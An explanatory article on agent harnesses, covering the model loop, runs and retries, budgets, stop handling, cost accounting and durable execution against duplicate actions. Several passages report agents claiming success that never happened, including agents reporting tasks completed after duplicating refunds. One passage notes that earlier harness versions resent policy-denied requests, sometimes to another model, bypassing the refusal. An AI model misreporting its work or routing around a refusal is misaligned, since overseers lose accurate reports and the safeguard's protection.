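# Agent harnesses: how runs of autonomous AI systems are defined, retried, budgeted and ended

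## What an agent harness is and what counts as a run

An agent harness is the program that runs a large language model as an agent. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file, run a command or send an email. The harness sends the model a request, carries out any actions the reply calls for, adds the results and sends the conversation back. It repeats this until something ends the work. The coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are harnesses with a language model inside.

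The word "harness" comes from the straps that tie a draught horse to a cart, and software engineers already used "test harness" for the scripts that run a piece of code under controlled conditions. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions for an agent harness. It must have a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; tools that reach something outside the model; management of what text the model receives; and at least one control that does not depend on whether the model follows instructions. Everyday usage is looser. Some people call the whole product a harness, and others use the word for the software that gives test tasks to an agent and marks the results. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes deciding how to recover from failures and when execution may stop among the harness's functions.

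Early agents had little of this. In the spring of 2023, the open-source programs AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave a model a broad goal and let it write its own next task. Little would end the loop except the user losing patience or running out of money. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, April 2026) describes harnesses that keep a job going for days, store the plan and progress notes in files, and run a separate check on the result.

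### The loop

In outline, the core of a harness is short:

```
record = [instructions, task]
loop:
    if over_limit():               end run, reason = "limit reached"
    reply = model(record)
    add reply to record
    if reply has no tool calls:    end run, reason = "finished"
    for each tool call in reply:
        result = carry_out(tool call)
        add result to record
```

A tool call is text in the model's reply that names an action and its details, such as a command to run, in an agreed format. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of the design decisions behind one desktop harness, treats the model's reply as a request rather than a decision, because the harness can refuse to carry out the call. The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the harness sends it the entire record every time. The run normally ends when a reply contains no tool call.

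### The terms, on a small example

Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a manual page for developers who build on Claude Code, gives a short example. The user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", which is a code file. The model's first reply calls for the test command, and the harness runs it and sends back three failures. The second reply calls for the contents of auth.ts and its test file. The third calls for an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth reply is a sentence reporting the fix, with no tool calls, so the loop ends.

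Each of those four passes is a *step*, meaning one request to the model plus the tool calls that follow from the reply. Together they make up the *run*, which covers everything from the start of work on the task to one recorded end. A *session* is the part of a run that happens within one context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. This run fits into a single session. If the user had asked for repairs to four hundred test files, the window would have filled up, and the harness might have started the model again from saved notes and files, which would have begun a second session of the same run.

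Suppose the edit had fixed only two of the three tests. The edit and the test result form one *attempt*, which is a try at all or part of the task followed by a verdict, in this case a fail. If the model then edits the file again, that is a *retry*, another try after a failed attempt or a failed call within the same run. If a network connection drops, the harness retries by sending the same request again. A *rerun* is a new run of the same task that replaces one that crashed or that the user abandoned. A retry normally uses what remains of the run's allowance and leaves the failure in the run's record, whereas a rerun starts with a new allowance and a clean record. Anyone who counts only the last run of each task will therefore overstate how often the agent succeeds.

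Products use these words differently, especially *turn*. For Anthropic, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the auth.ts job takes four. *Setting Limits*, part of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) manual for its evaluation software, Inspect, likewise defines a turn as a single model reply. But Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses the word for the whole exchange from the user's message to the agent's answer, which may include hundreds of tool calls, and Joshi uses it in much the same way. A limit of 50 turns is therefore moderate in Claude Code but would hardly restrict an agent if turns were counted in OpenAI's sense.

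The meaning of *run* also varies. *Budget*, a manual page for the software company Docker's agent program, describes a spending cap on "a single run", but the program adds up spending across every message the user sends in a conversation. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents each problem four times and counted each attempt as a separate run.

### Four ways to end

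In the auth.ts example, the agent ended the run by producing a reply without tool calls. Claude Code and Codex both end runs this way by default, but such a reply is weak evidence that the work is done. Osmani writes that models asked whether they are done say yes more often than they should. Macedo describes a worse case, in which an agent hits an obstacle and reports a success that never happened. The closing sentence in Anthropic's example, about three passing tests, is true, but the loop would also have ended if the model had written that sentence as its first reply, before any test had run.

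A harness can instead leave the decision to an outside check, known as a *gate*, and count the run as finished only if the check passes. For example, the harness might run the tests itself or give the work to a second model or a person to review.

A limit can also end the run, whether or not the task is done. With a cap of two steps, the auth.ts run would stop before the edit. With a cap of three, the tests would already pass, but Claude Code would record an error because the closing sentence needs a fourth step. Docker records whether a run hit a limit separately from whether it succeeded. A sample record in its manual shows a run that reached its spending limit and still passed its evaluation.

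The remaining runs end because a person presses Stop or because something breaks, such as the harness's own process or the connection to the provider. A well-designed harness records which of the four causes ended the run as its *end reason*. Without that record, Joshi notes, finished work looks the same as work that failed partway through.

When a limit or a person stops a run, it also matters how. A *hard stop* cuts the agent off at once, whatever state the work is in. A *controlled stop* leaves the work, its records and any outside systems in a known, safe state. If someone killed the process during the third step of the example, between the edit and the tests, auth.ts would hold an untested change and no record would show whether it worked. A controlled stop at that moment would let the tests finish or restore the old file, record which it did, and then close. The difference is small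 for one file of code but can be very large for a half-finished database migration. A controlled stop takes longer, though, and relies on a harness that still works properly, so a person watching an agent do damage may reasonably prefer a hard stop. Even a hard stop can fail, as in one of Joshi's tests, where the harness reported a command as aborted while the command ran to its end.

### Budgets and what they miss

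A *budget* is a ceiling that someone declares in advance. Some harnesses cap the number of attempts, but the usual ceilings are on steps, tokens, money and clock time. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, typically a word or less, that models read and write and that providers charge for.)

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of steps, which stops an agent that is stuck in a loop. It doesn't limit the size of each step, so one step can still read an enormous file or start a command that runs all night. If a limit applies to each agent separately, a run can get around it by starting sub-agents, which are helpers that handle parts of the task. Docker prevents this by making all the agents in a run share one budget.

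A token limit can stop a run that reads an enormous file, but not one stuck on a hung command, because a hung command uses no tokens. It also treats tokens with very different prices alike, so Inspect lets users weight the count, for example by counting only a tenth of the input tokens.

To enforce a spending limit, a harness needs to know the price of each model. If a model has no known price, Docker's program warns the user and adds nothing to the total, while Inspect raises an error. Claude Code can calculate the cost of a response only after receiving it, so spending can exceed the limit by the cost of one response, plus whatever any sub-agents spend before they stop. All three harnesses calculate cost from token use, so their totals leave out anything the agent buys through its tools, such as rented servers.

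A time limit can stop a hung command if the harness can interrupt it. Docker's program checks its limits only between steps and lets a tool that has already started run to its end. It counts only the time the agents spend working, so the budget does not run out while the user is away. Inspect offers limits on both working time and total time, and its manual advises users to set both, because working time can undercount and a task can run far past the working-time limit. Neither working time nor total time shows how fast a run is spending money, and a large team of agents working in parallel can spend a lot in ten minutes.

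These limits on steps, tokens, cost and time don't measure whether the work is good or harmful. An agent can delete the wrong database in a single step that takes perhaps a second and uses a few hundred tokens, costing a fraction of a cent.

### Why long runs cost more than they seem to

Steps get more expensive as a run goes on, because the harness sends the whole record each time. Say the first request holds c tokens and each step adds d. Request number k then holds c + (k − 1)·d tokens, and a run of n steps sends a total of

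n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With c = 5,000 and d = 2,000, a run of 50 steps sends 2.7 million tokens and a run of 100 steps sends 10.4 million, nearly four times as many for twice the steps. The hundredth request alone holds 203,000.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) derives the same kind of curve and compares it with a harness that keeps every request at a fixed size W. The total over n steps is then n·W, which grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Real harnesses move towards this with *compaction*. Codex, as Bolin explains, replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a threshold, and Claude Code does something similar. Anthropic warns that the summary may lose specific instructions from early in the conversation.

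*Prompt caching* also reduces the cost. The provider stores the intermediate results of processing a request and reuses them if the next request begins with exactly the same tokens. It charges less for the reused part, roughly a tenth of the normal price according to *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Caching suits agents because each request is the previous one with something added at the end. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) analysed one developer's use of Claude Code over 28 days and found a cache hit rate of 99.3%, which cut the bill by 88.6%.

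Bolin points out that with cache hits, computation grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically. But providers still charge for every cached token on every request, so the cost still has a quadratic term, though at a lower price per token. *Expensively Quadratic*, by exe.dev, which makes the coding agent Shelley, shows this with real conversations. At the Anthropic rates exe.dev quotes, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the input price and writing to it costs one and a quarter times the input price. If the cache never misses, the input in the example above costs as much as about 390,000 ordinary tokens for 50 steps and 1.27 million for 100. Caching cuts the cost of the longer run by 88%, but doubling the steps still more than triples the cost.

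One routine coding conversation at exe.dev cost $12.93. Cached reads made up half the cost by the time the context reached 27,500 tokens, and 87% by the end. Alderson's *Watch out for cache read costs* prices a 100-step session on newer models at $21.34 with Claude Opus 5, including $16.31 for cached reads, and at $36.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol, including $29.55 for cached reads. Alderson estimates that taking 10% fewer steps would save about 16%.

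Caching does not change the number of tokens the model processes, as *FlowPlan* (2026) notes, so a run can hit a token ceiling while its bill is still small. Caching can also fail without an error message, as happened with 108 of the 120 caching defects that Zhang and colleagues examined, all of which developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In a typical case, a timestamp at the top of the instructions changes with every request, so nothing after it matches the cache. The agent still gives correct answers, and only the bill goes up. In the 100-step example, losing caching completely would make the input about eight times as expensive under the same step ceiling.

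The formula also needs a value for n, which nobody knows before the run. Bai and colleagues ran eight models of the 2025 generation on 500 software repair tasks. Across four runs at the same task, the highest token count was on average about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases thirty times. Using more tokens did little for accuracy, which tended to peak at a middling token count. The models' forecasts of their own token use were consistently too low and correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best. The models also generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. Bai and colleagues suspect that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop, which leaves the harness to end the run.

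## How one desktop harness ends a turn and retries failed calls

Programmers rarely write down what a harness should do when a reply breaks off or a provider stops responding, so the next builder faces the same problems again. Joshi recorded these decisions on 30 cards for Crewroom, Joshi's private desktop harness. Each card lists the options and their drawbacks, a rule that should hold whichever option the builder picks, known ways to break the rule, and a test. Joshi defines a turn as the period from the message that starts work until the harness gives control back, however many steps that takes.

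The rules on the cards contain 83 clauses. Joshi labels 56 of them Tested, meaning that a test in Crewroom passed. Another 12 are Believed, mostly because Joshi reasoned them out or saw them once, and 15 are Open, meaning unresolved or false in Crewroom. Joshi also ran Crewroom against a 30-item checklist made from the cards. Of those items, 11 held, 14 failed, and 5 went untested. A single counterexample was enough to fail an item, and the 14 failures come from 12 distinct observations.

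Joshi built the harness, wrote the checklist and was the only person to score the results. Most scenarios ran once, in a mode without a window, against a script that stood in for the model provider. Joshi has not published the tests, so nobody else can check the passes. The failures are easier to believe, because a builder has little reason to invent faults in their own product.

### One recorded reason for every ending

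A Crewroom turn can end because the model finishes, the person presses Stop, or the turn reaches its limit of about 100 steps. It can also end because it reaches a spending cap, a reply reaches its length cap, a provider's safety check stops it, or a failure persists after retries. A hook, which is a program the user sets to run at fixed points, can also end the turn. Joshi's rule is that the harness must record exactly one end reason for every turn. The harness must also show that reason on screen unless the turn finished normally, and it must store and show exactly one closing message.

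The rule is easy to break. Code that handles an error locally may then record the turn as "completed", so the failure counts as a success. Or one of the paths that repeat the loop may skip the step counter, so a turn that keeps taking that path never reaches its limit. Counters can also restart by design. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a message still waiting when a turn hits its limit starts a new turn with a new count.

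Cut-off replies cause another failure. Providers send a reply in pieces and end it with a *stop reason*, a field that shows whether the model finished, requested a tool call or reached a token limit. If the connection closes without a stop reason, the reply may be incomplete. Crewroom showed and stored such a reply as complete and exited with code 0, which by convention signals success to the script that started it.

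To test the rule, Joshi wrote a script that lists every exit in the code that runs a turn. It found 62, counting the points where the loop repeats. Joshi then put a probe before each exit and ran the whole test suite, which uses a scripted provider that fails on demand and a fake clock that reduces minutes of waiting to milliseconds. The suite reached all 62 exits, 61 of them through scenarios with an injected fault. A separate set of 65 general scenarios reached only 16, so testing a harness mainly on ordinary work would leave most of its exits untested.

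The suite passed on the same version of Crewroom that stored the half reply as complete. It compares each run with a recording of earlier behaviour, and Joshi notes that this cannot catch behaviour that was already wrong when the recording was made. Reaching an exit shows that the code ran, but a test must also check that the code recorded the right reason. Joshi suggests sending every ending through a single function that writes the record and updates the screen, so that the two always match and a reviewer can list all the callers.

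The clause about a single closing message led to a small experiment with one small model, which wrote its closing message twice, in different words, in 3 of 10 runs. It did so in 5 of 10 runs when instructed not to repeat itself, and in 4 of 10 when the tool result was also reworded. A rule in the display code reduced this to 0 of 10. Ten runs are too few to show that the instruction made things worse, but the display rule does not depend on what the model writes.

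Other products record fewer reasons for stopping. Anthropic's list consists of success, reaching the turn limit, reaching the budget limit, an error during execution, and failure to produce output in the required format. A cancelled request and a provider outage both count as an "error during execution", so developers can't tell from that label alone whether a person intervened. Qoder, another coding agent, uses a similar label and advises developers to retry only if the cause is temporary, which they must check using a separate error code.

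### Which failures to retry

Joshi's failure table has 23 rows. These are the main kinds, with Crewroom's response to each.

| Failure | Crewroom's response |
|---|---|
| Bad credentials | Refreshes a login token or key once, then stops |
| Request too large | Shrinks the content once and resends it |
| Conversation too long for the context window | Summarises and resends, at most three times |
| Rate limit of a minute or less | Waits the stated time and retries within a small budget |
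| Longer rate limit | Switches account or model, or stops |
| Used-up plan | Never retries; tries the next account, then a backup model, or stops |
| Overloaded provider | Retries with growing waits; switches to a backup model if there is one |
| No reply at all | Retries one to five times, depending on the model family |
| Dropped connection | Retries with growing waits, within a budget |
| Refusal by a safety check | Asks once more with a note, and runs none of the refused calls |
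| Reply blocked by a content filter | Asks up to five times with growing waits |

A retry makes sense only if the next try could turn out differently. Resending a wrong key only delays the error message, so a retry helps only if the harness can get a new key first. According to Anthropic's error guide, Claude Code can rerun a user's script to get a fresh key and then retry. Earlier versions used the full retry budget on a failing Google Cloud login before showing the error, but the current version stops after two retries.

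An oversized request also needs to change before a retry. Claude Code lowers the amount of output it requests, and summarises the conversation if that cannot make the request fit. Before a fix in 2026, it could keep resending a reduced request that was still too large until it ran out of retries.

Rate limits are harder to handle because one status code, 429, covers several situations. Anthropic returns it both when a customer sends requests too fast, a problem that may clear in seconds, and when the customer reaches a monthly spending cap, in which case requests keep failing until access resumes. The reply for a capped account also lacks the "retry-after" field that tells a program how long to wait. Crewroom sorts such errors partly by their wording, which Joshi calls fragile. A message such as "Weekly limit, try again in two days" can match a phrase meant for short limits, and the harness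 then keeps retrying even though the limit will last for days. According to its *Retry policy*, the harness OpenClaw also uses a 60-second cutoff. It treats a longer stated wait as an error and can then switch to another account or model.

When a provider sends nothing, a harness can't tell whether the model is still thinking or the provider has failed. Crewroom sets separate time limits for the start of a reply and for gaps within it, with longer limits for slow models. It also counts a *heartbeat*, a small message that shows the connection is still open, as activity. Joshi tested this with a relay, a program that sits between Crewroom and the provider and injects faults. When the relay delayed a reply by 60 seconds, Crewroom kept waiting because its limit was 300 seconds, and it got the reply from a single request. Some harnesses give up after about 30 seconds and would have sent the request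 again. If no reply comes, Crewroom stops after about ten minutes when a person is present and after an hour or more when nobody is.

Crewroom and Claude Code both show a waiting message after 20 seconds of silence, but Crewroom showed nothing for the first 300 seconds when run without a window.

If the connection drops during a reply, Claude Code resends the request only if the model had not yet completed any text or tool call. Otherwise, it keeps what arrived, runs the completed calls and continues from their results. Resending at that point could repeat an action. For example, if the harness had already sent an email the model asked for, the new reply would probably contain the same call, and the email would go out twice.

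Crewroom starts only read-only calls before a reply is complete, so it can discard a broken reply and request another, though it then reads some files twice. Reading a file is an *idempotent action*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, states that calls with side effects are unsafe to retry unless they are idempotent.

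Retrying a refused request can bypass the refusal. Some organisations use a policy check that can deny requests because of their content. Claude Code now reports the denial and stops, but earlier versions could resend a denied request, sometimes to a different model, before the user saw anything. Crewroom has a related fault. When a scripted provider returned a refusal, Crewroom reported an empty reply and asked again, so the user never learned that the model had refused.

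### How long to wait

Retrying at once is risky when the provider is overloaded, because every retry adds to the load. The usual remedy is *exponential backoff*, in which the maximum wait doubles after each failure up to a cap. AWS's *Retry behavior*, a manual page for programs that call Amazon's cloud services, uses this formula:

delay = random(0, 1) × min(cap, base × 2^r)

Here r is 0 for the first retry, 1 for the second and so on. The cap is 20 seconds. The base is 50 milliseconds for network and server errors and one second for responses that signal the program to slow down. With the one-second base, the longest possible waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 20 seconds, and the average waits are half as long. Crewroom's waits grow from half a second to about 32 seconds. If they double each time, the seventh wait is 32 seconds and the seven waits add up to 63.5 seconds before any randomness.

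The random factor, called *jitter*, spreads out the retries. If a thousand programs failed at the same moment and all waited exactly one second, they would retry together and overload the service again.

Backoff slows the retries of one request, but the next request starts again from the shortest wait. An agent sends many requests in a run, so it can keep retrying throughout a long outage. AWS adds an allowance of 500 points per client, shared across that client's requests. Each retry after a network or server error uses 14 points, and successful requests restore points. About 35 failed retries in a row use up the allowance, and the client then returns errors without retrying until successful requests restore enough points.

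### How retries multiply

Retries can help a great deal when failures are independent. If a service answers a fraction a of requests, a program that retries up to n times succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − a)^(n + 1)

*Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* (Ghadge, 2024) gives the example of a service that answers 99% of requests, or 99.99% with a single retry. This calculation doesn't hold in an outage, because every try fails for the same reason and retries only add traffic.

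Traffic grows quickly when several layers of software each retry on their own. In Ghadge's example, service W calls X, X calls Y, and Y calls Z, and each caller makes up to three attempts. If Z is down, Y calls it three times and reports failure to X. X tries Y three times, so Z receives nine calls, and W tries X three times, which raises the total to 3³ = 27. The Amazon Builders' Library points out that with five layers the total is 3⁵ = 243.

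A builder can create such a stack by accident. Anthropic's code libraries for calling its models retry a failed request twice by default, for three attempts in total. If the builder wraps each request in another loop of three attempts, and the main loop also tries a failed step three times, one failing request can go out 27 times.

Joshi's rule against this requires stated limits on the total time and attempts for one *failure episode*, which runs from the first failure until an answer arrives or either limit is reached. It also forbids any layer from retrying a failure that another layer has already retried. One way to meet both requirements is to let a single function decide what happens next, based on the kind of error, the attempts so far, the time elapsed and whether anyone is watching. Ghadge likewise recommends leaving retries to one or two layers.

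Retrying at the top layer repeats work that already succeeded in lower layers, and for an agent that could mean repeating a whole turn with all its tool calls. OpenClaw instead retries the single request, and leaves short retries to the provider's library.

Crewroom eventually stops retrying, but it doesn't report the total number of requests it made. In each of three runs, the relay answered every request with an overload error, and Crewroom made six rounds of three attempts, 18 requests in all, before giving up after about 260 seconds. The attempt counter restarted each round and never went above "2 of 10", the log recorded three attempts, and the final message included no number.

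The time on the screen was also wrong. Crewroom ends an episode after five long waits or after ten minutes, whichever comes first, but the screen showed only the ten-minute limit. The runs ended about five minutes before the time shown, so anyone who came back at that time would have found the work already stopped.

### What Stop has to reach

When a person presses Stop, a turn may have a request on its way to the model, several tool calls queued, a command running, a question awaiting approval and a few helper agents at work, and it may also be waiting to retry. Under Joshi's rule, once the harness has accepted the stop, it starts no more tools and sends no new requests to the model. A harness that checks for a stop only once per step can still start another tool, so Joshi recommends checking before every tool and every request.

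Each kind of unfinished work needs its own treatment:

- **Queued calls** never start. The harness still has to give each one a result, such as "did not run", because the model's record would otherwise contain calls with no outcome.
- **Running commands** often start further processes, known as *child processes*. The harness has to end the whole group, since ending only the command can leave its children at work.
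- **Approval requests** close, so that a late click on "Allow" does nothing. The model must learn that nobody refused, or it may take the closed request for a ban.
- **Helper agents** stop too, and their records show who stopped them.

Commands that earlier turns left running in the background may continue, as long as the harness tells the model about them.

Joshi's tests press Stop at several points, including before a request goes out, during a reply, while a tool runs and during a wait between retries. The tests repeat the two cases most prone to timing errors, an open approval request and a slow hook, thirty times each. One of the stop tests failed once in ten runs, and Joshi found no cause.

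In the self-assessment, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keystroke for stopping a program, four seconds into a 30-second command. Crewroom sent no new requests, but it reported the command as aborted while the command was still running. In all three runs, the command took full effect and Crewroom then exited with the code for success. If the command had been deleting customer records, both the person and the model would have had a false account of which records were left.

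When Joshi killed Crewroom during a command, the command ended too, again in all three runs. In this harness and mode, killing the harness therefore worked better than using Stop, which was meant to be orderly. After a kill, the work has to be resumed without repeating an action, a problem that crash-recovery platforms address. Time limits had the same weakness as Stop. A command with a three-second limit kept running after Crewroom reported that it had timed out, and it held up the turn for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still running a second after Crewroom exited.

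These faults matter because people use the stop button. In logs of one person's use of Crewroom over about three weeks, Joshi counted 320 completed turns and 40 that the person had stopped. The step limit ended three turns and the loop guard ended one. The logs also record 38 retries, but these cover a different period, so they can be compared only roughly with the turn counts.

### Counting the cost of failed attempts

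A reply that the harness throws away may still cost money. Triton AI's *Errors and retries*, a guide to the University of California San Diego's model service, warns that a retry can create a second response and a second charge. Joshi's rule is that the total cost must equal the sum of every request the provider billed, each counted once. A harness will report too little if it counts only the replies it keeps, and too much if it counts usage again when it switches models. The cost of helper agents counts toward the chat that started them.

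If a model has no known price, Crewroom shows "unknown" instead of zero and will not start a run that has a spending cap. It can check the cap after replies and after tools finish, and it can do so for each account key, since a key may have its own budget.

Crewroom passed this item, but the test showed only that it recorded every request that returned usage figures. The test did not establish what happens if a connection drops before the figures arrive and the provider charges anyway. Joshi also saw background calls, such as those that check commands or save memories, that were not included in any task's cost. One of Claude Code's usage fields covers only the main agent, not its helpers, and its final report after a crash may show a cost of zero.

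### Which choices are common

Joshi also tried ten other harnesses by hand but did not record their versions or the dates, so the comparison is from memory. Because Joshi took some of Crewroom's rules from these harnesses, their agreement with Crewroom is weak support for those rules.

Harnesses commonly start read-only calls while the reply is still arriving, and run them again after a retry. Many switch to a backup model only when the chosen one is overloaded or unavailable. When a command keeps running in the background, they tend to end the turn and start a new one when the command finishes. Of the five harnesses where Joshi could see how long an approval request stays open, four set no time limit, so an unanswered request can hold up a turn indefinitely.

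The harnesses differ most where the right design choice is unclear. Some treat 30 seconds without output as a failure, while others change a colour after 10 seconds or show a message after 60. If a reply ends without a stop reason, some resend the request and others keep the text and have the model continue. One harness summarises the conversation when the context window is half full, and another does so at 85%.

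Joshi found no harness that performs runtime checks on claims unsupported by a tool call, so a harness can record an unfounded report of success as a normal finish.

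## Recovering from a crash without repeating an action: durable execution platforms

When a harness crashes, it loses whatever it held only in memory, such as the latest results and the step count. Restarting the task from the beginning would repeat every action the agent had already taken. *Durable execution* platforms avoid this by storing the result of each completed action in a database outside the harness, so another process can continue from there. Temporal is one such platform. Its manual mostly uses examples like pizza orders and card payments, but the same method works for agents.

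### Recording and replaying a run

Temporal divides a program into a *workflow*, which is the code that decides what happens next, and *activities*, which are single actions that reach the outside world. In an agent, the loop is the workflow, and each model request or tool call is an activity. Processes called *workers* run the code, and a separate server keeps an ordered record of the run, called the *event history*.

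Suppose an agent handles complaints for a shop. A customer paid $100 for a lamp that arrived scratched, and the agent is about to refund $40 when its worker crashes. With the method in Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK*, the run would go like this:

1. The server records the start of the run and its input, the customer's complaint.
2. The workflow calls for a model request. A worker sends it, and the server records the reply, which asks for the order details.
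3. The server records the order details in the same way, and then a second model reply, which calls for a $40 refund.
4. The worker crashes before it can pass on the call for the refund. After ten seconds, the default time limit, the server gives the workflow to another worker.
5. The new worker fetches the history and runs the workflow code from the top. Each time the code calls for an activity that the history lists as complete, the worker supplies the recorded result and does not carry out the activity again.
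6. The code reaches the refund, which has no match in the history, so the worker carries on normally from there.

Mistral AI's *Events* describes the same method in that company's workflow product.

Replay works only if the code calls for the same activities in the same order every time. Temporal's manual gives the example of a program that waits four hours if a random number is 50 or more. The number is 84 in the original run, so the history contains a wait. During replay it is 14, so the code skips the wait, no longer matches the history and cannot continue. By default the server keeps retrying, but the run makes no progress until the mismatch goes away, for example because a programmer fixes the code.

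A language model is unpredictable in the same way. If the new worker called the model again to decide what to do about the lamp, the reply might be to send a replacement instead of a refund, which would not match the rest of the history. A platform that did not check the replay against the history could then send a replacement to a customer who already had the refund. Temporal therefore tells developers to put model calls in activities, so that replay reads the reply from the history. If a worker crashes after receiving a reply but before the server records it, the next worker has to call the model again. This costs money but does no other harm, because the workflow acts only on recorded replies.

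Cloudflare's platform for agents saves checkpoints instead of replaying code. According to Cloudflare's *Durable execution with fibers*, the platform removes an agent from memory after about 70 to 140 seconds without activity, and restarts it once or twice a day for software updates. Developers choose where their code saves its progress. After a restart, Cloudflare passes the last checkpoint to a recovery function that they also write, which can resume the work, start over or do nothing. If they don't write one, the default function logs a warning and deletes the record.

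This approach doesn't require predictable code, but the agent loses anything the developer forgot to save. If an agent with a cap of 100 steps kept its count only in memory, it would get another 100 steps after every restart. Temporal would rebuild the count during replay. Saving less often also means repeating more work after a crash, as LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* notes about a similar system.

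### A $40 refund with an unknown outcome

Now suppose the worker crashes a moment later, after starting the refund. The history shows that the server scheduled the refund but contains no result. The request may never have left the worker, it may still be on its way, or the payment company may already have sent the money. The harness cannot determine which is true, and it has three options.

It can retry, which is Temporal's default. If the original refund went through, the customer now gets $80. The payment company has no reason to reject the second refund, because the two total less than the $100 the customer paid.

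The developer can instead turn off retries by setting the maximum number of attempts to one. The activity then can't send the $40 refund twice, but it may not send it at all. Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* warns that if the worker crashes after the refund succeeds, the result is lost, and the workflow receives an error even though the money has moved. The limit also covers only one activity, so if the harness passes the error to the model and the model requests the refund again, a new activity can send another $40.

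The remaining option is to retry with an *idempotency key*, a unique label that stays the same on every try. The payment company stores the key with the first refund. If another request arrives with that key, the company sends no more money. The table shows how much the customer receives in each case.

| What happened to the first request | Retry | Do not retry | Retry with a key |
|---|---|---|---|
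| It never arrived | $40 | $0 | $40 |
| It took effect before the crash | $80 | $40 | $40 |
| It takes effect after the retry | $80 | $40 | $40 |

Retrying until an action succeeds gives *at-least-once execution*, in which the action happens one or more times. Never retrying gives *at-most-once execution*, in which it happens once or not at all. Temporal runs activities at least once by default and at most once with retries disabled, according to *Execution Guarantees of Activities*, a thread on its forum.

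Temporal's *Activity Definition* also states that an activity with retries will be "observed as completed exactly once". This means the event history will contain one completion even if the activity ran several times. Temporal cannot guarantee that a refund is paid only once, because the history and the payment company's accounts are separate databases, and a crash can always come after one has changed and before the other has. Recording the refund before sending it would not help, since a crash in between would leave a record of a refund that never happened. Only the payment company can check, when a request arrives, whether that refund has already been paid.

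Temporal suggests making the key by combining the run ID and the activity ID. The key stays the same when Temporal retries the activity, but a rerun has a new run ID and therefore a new key. If someone restarts the whole task, the payment company will treat the second refund as a separate one. A key based on the customer's complaint number would prevent that. Cloudflare similarly lets an incoming job carry a key from the outside service that sent it, so that a job delivered twice starts only once.

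### Checking before a retry

If the payment company doesn't accept keys, the harness can check whether the refund went through before sending it again. Cloudflare's *Rules of Workflows* recommends this for charges, because a request can still go through when the service fails partway. The check prevents a second refund only if the first has already taken effect and the lookup is up to date.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot guarantee a single refund unless there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in transit. Suppose a request has either vanished or will take effect after δ seconds. In both cases the request times out and a lookup then shows no refund. To guarantee a refund when the request has vanished, the harness must resend it within some number of seconds, T. Lookups may be up to λ seconds out of date. If δ is greater than T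 + λ, the harness cannot distinguish the two cases before it resends, so it resends in both, and the customer whose request was only slow is refunded twice, for a total of $80.

If the payment company guaranteed that every request takes effect within Δ seconds or not at all, the harness could wait Δ + λ seconds and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

### How often agents repeat actions

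Li, who works at Microsoft, also measured how often agents repeat actions. Nine models worked through 25,930 test episodes in a sandbox with six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The sandbox injected faults into the connection to the services and kept a hidden record of every action that took effect. The agent never crashed, so the study tested how agents handle unknown outcomes but did not test recovery platforms.

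The tasks told the agents to do everything exactly once. When an action succeeded but the confirmation was lost, six stronger models repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked first whether it had gone through. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. When the original request was still in transit, checking misled the agents because the action had not happened yet, and even the stronger models repeated it in 56% of episodes.

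The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice. The agent sees no error then, so only a key sent in advance can prevent the duplicate. The figure mostly reflects the sandbox's design, in which only two of the eleven kinds of non-idempotent action accepted a key. Li suspects that many real services accept keys for even fewer. The study does not show how often any of these faults occur in real use.

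When Li added keys to every such action, the agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness can prevent both mistakes by creating the key itself and reusing it.

Waiting before checking worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the correct result in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait raised the success rate only to 84%, and episodes took 50 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached keys automatically, agents succeeded in 94% of episodes and took a minute and a half.

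When the harness automatically retried timeouts and server errors without telling the model, success across all the faults in that experiment fell from 72% to 50%, because the harness repeated the action before the model could check.

Unreliable lookups also did harm. In episodes where the action had taken effect, the stronger models duplicated it about 30% of the time when they could look up past actions, compared with 13% when they had no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation. *Nexus* (2026), a proposed system for running agents across the cloud and personal devices, reuses recorded results after a crash but does not automatically repeat an action with an unknown outcome if repeating it would be unsafe.

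How the harness reports a crash to the model also affects whether the model repeats an action. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* describes a harness that marks an interrupted tool call as an error, so that the model does not silently run it again. But an error can suggest that the action failed when it may have succeeded. In Li's tests, the weaker models repeated the action in 47% of episodes when a service returned an error after completing it. Li recommends telling the model plainly that the outcome is unknown.

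When the original request had never taken effect, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes. But in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second refund.

### Settings for a stuck agent

Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures* explains the time limits for activities. Together with the retry settings, these are the main controls:

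| Setting | Default | Effect on a stuck agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum attempts | Unlimited | Ends an activity that keeps failing |
| Time limit for one attempt | None | Gives up on an attempt that hangs or whose worker has crashed |
| Time limit for all attempts | Unlimited | Ends an activity after a total time, including retries |
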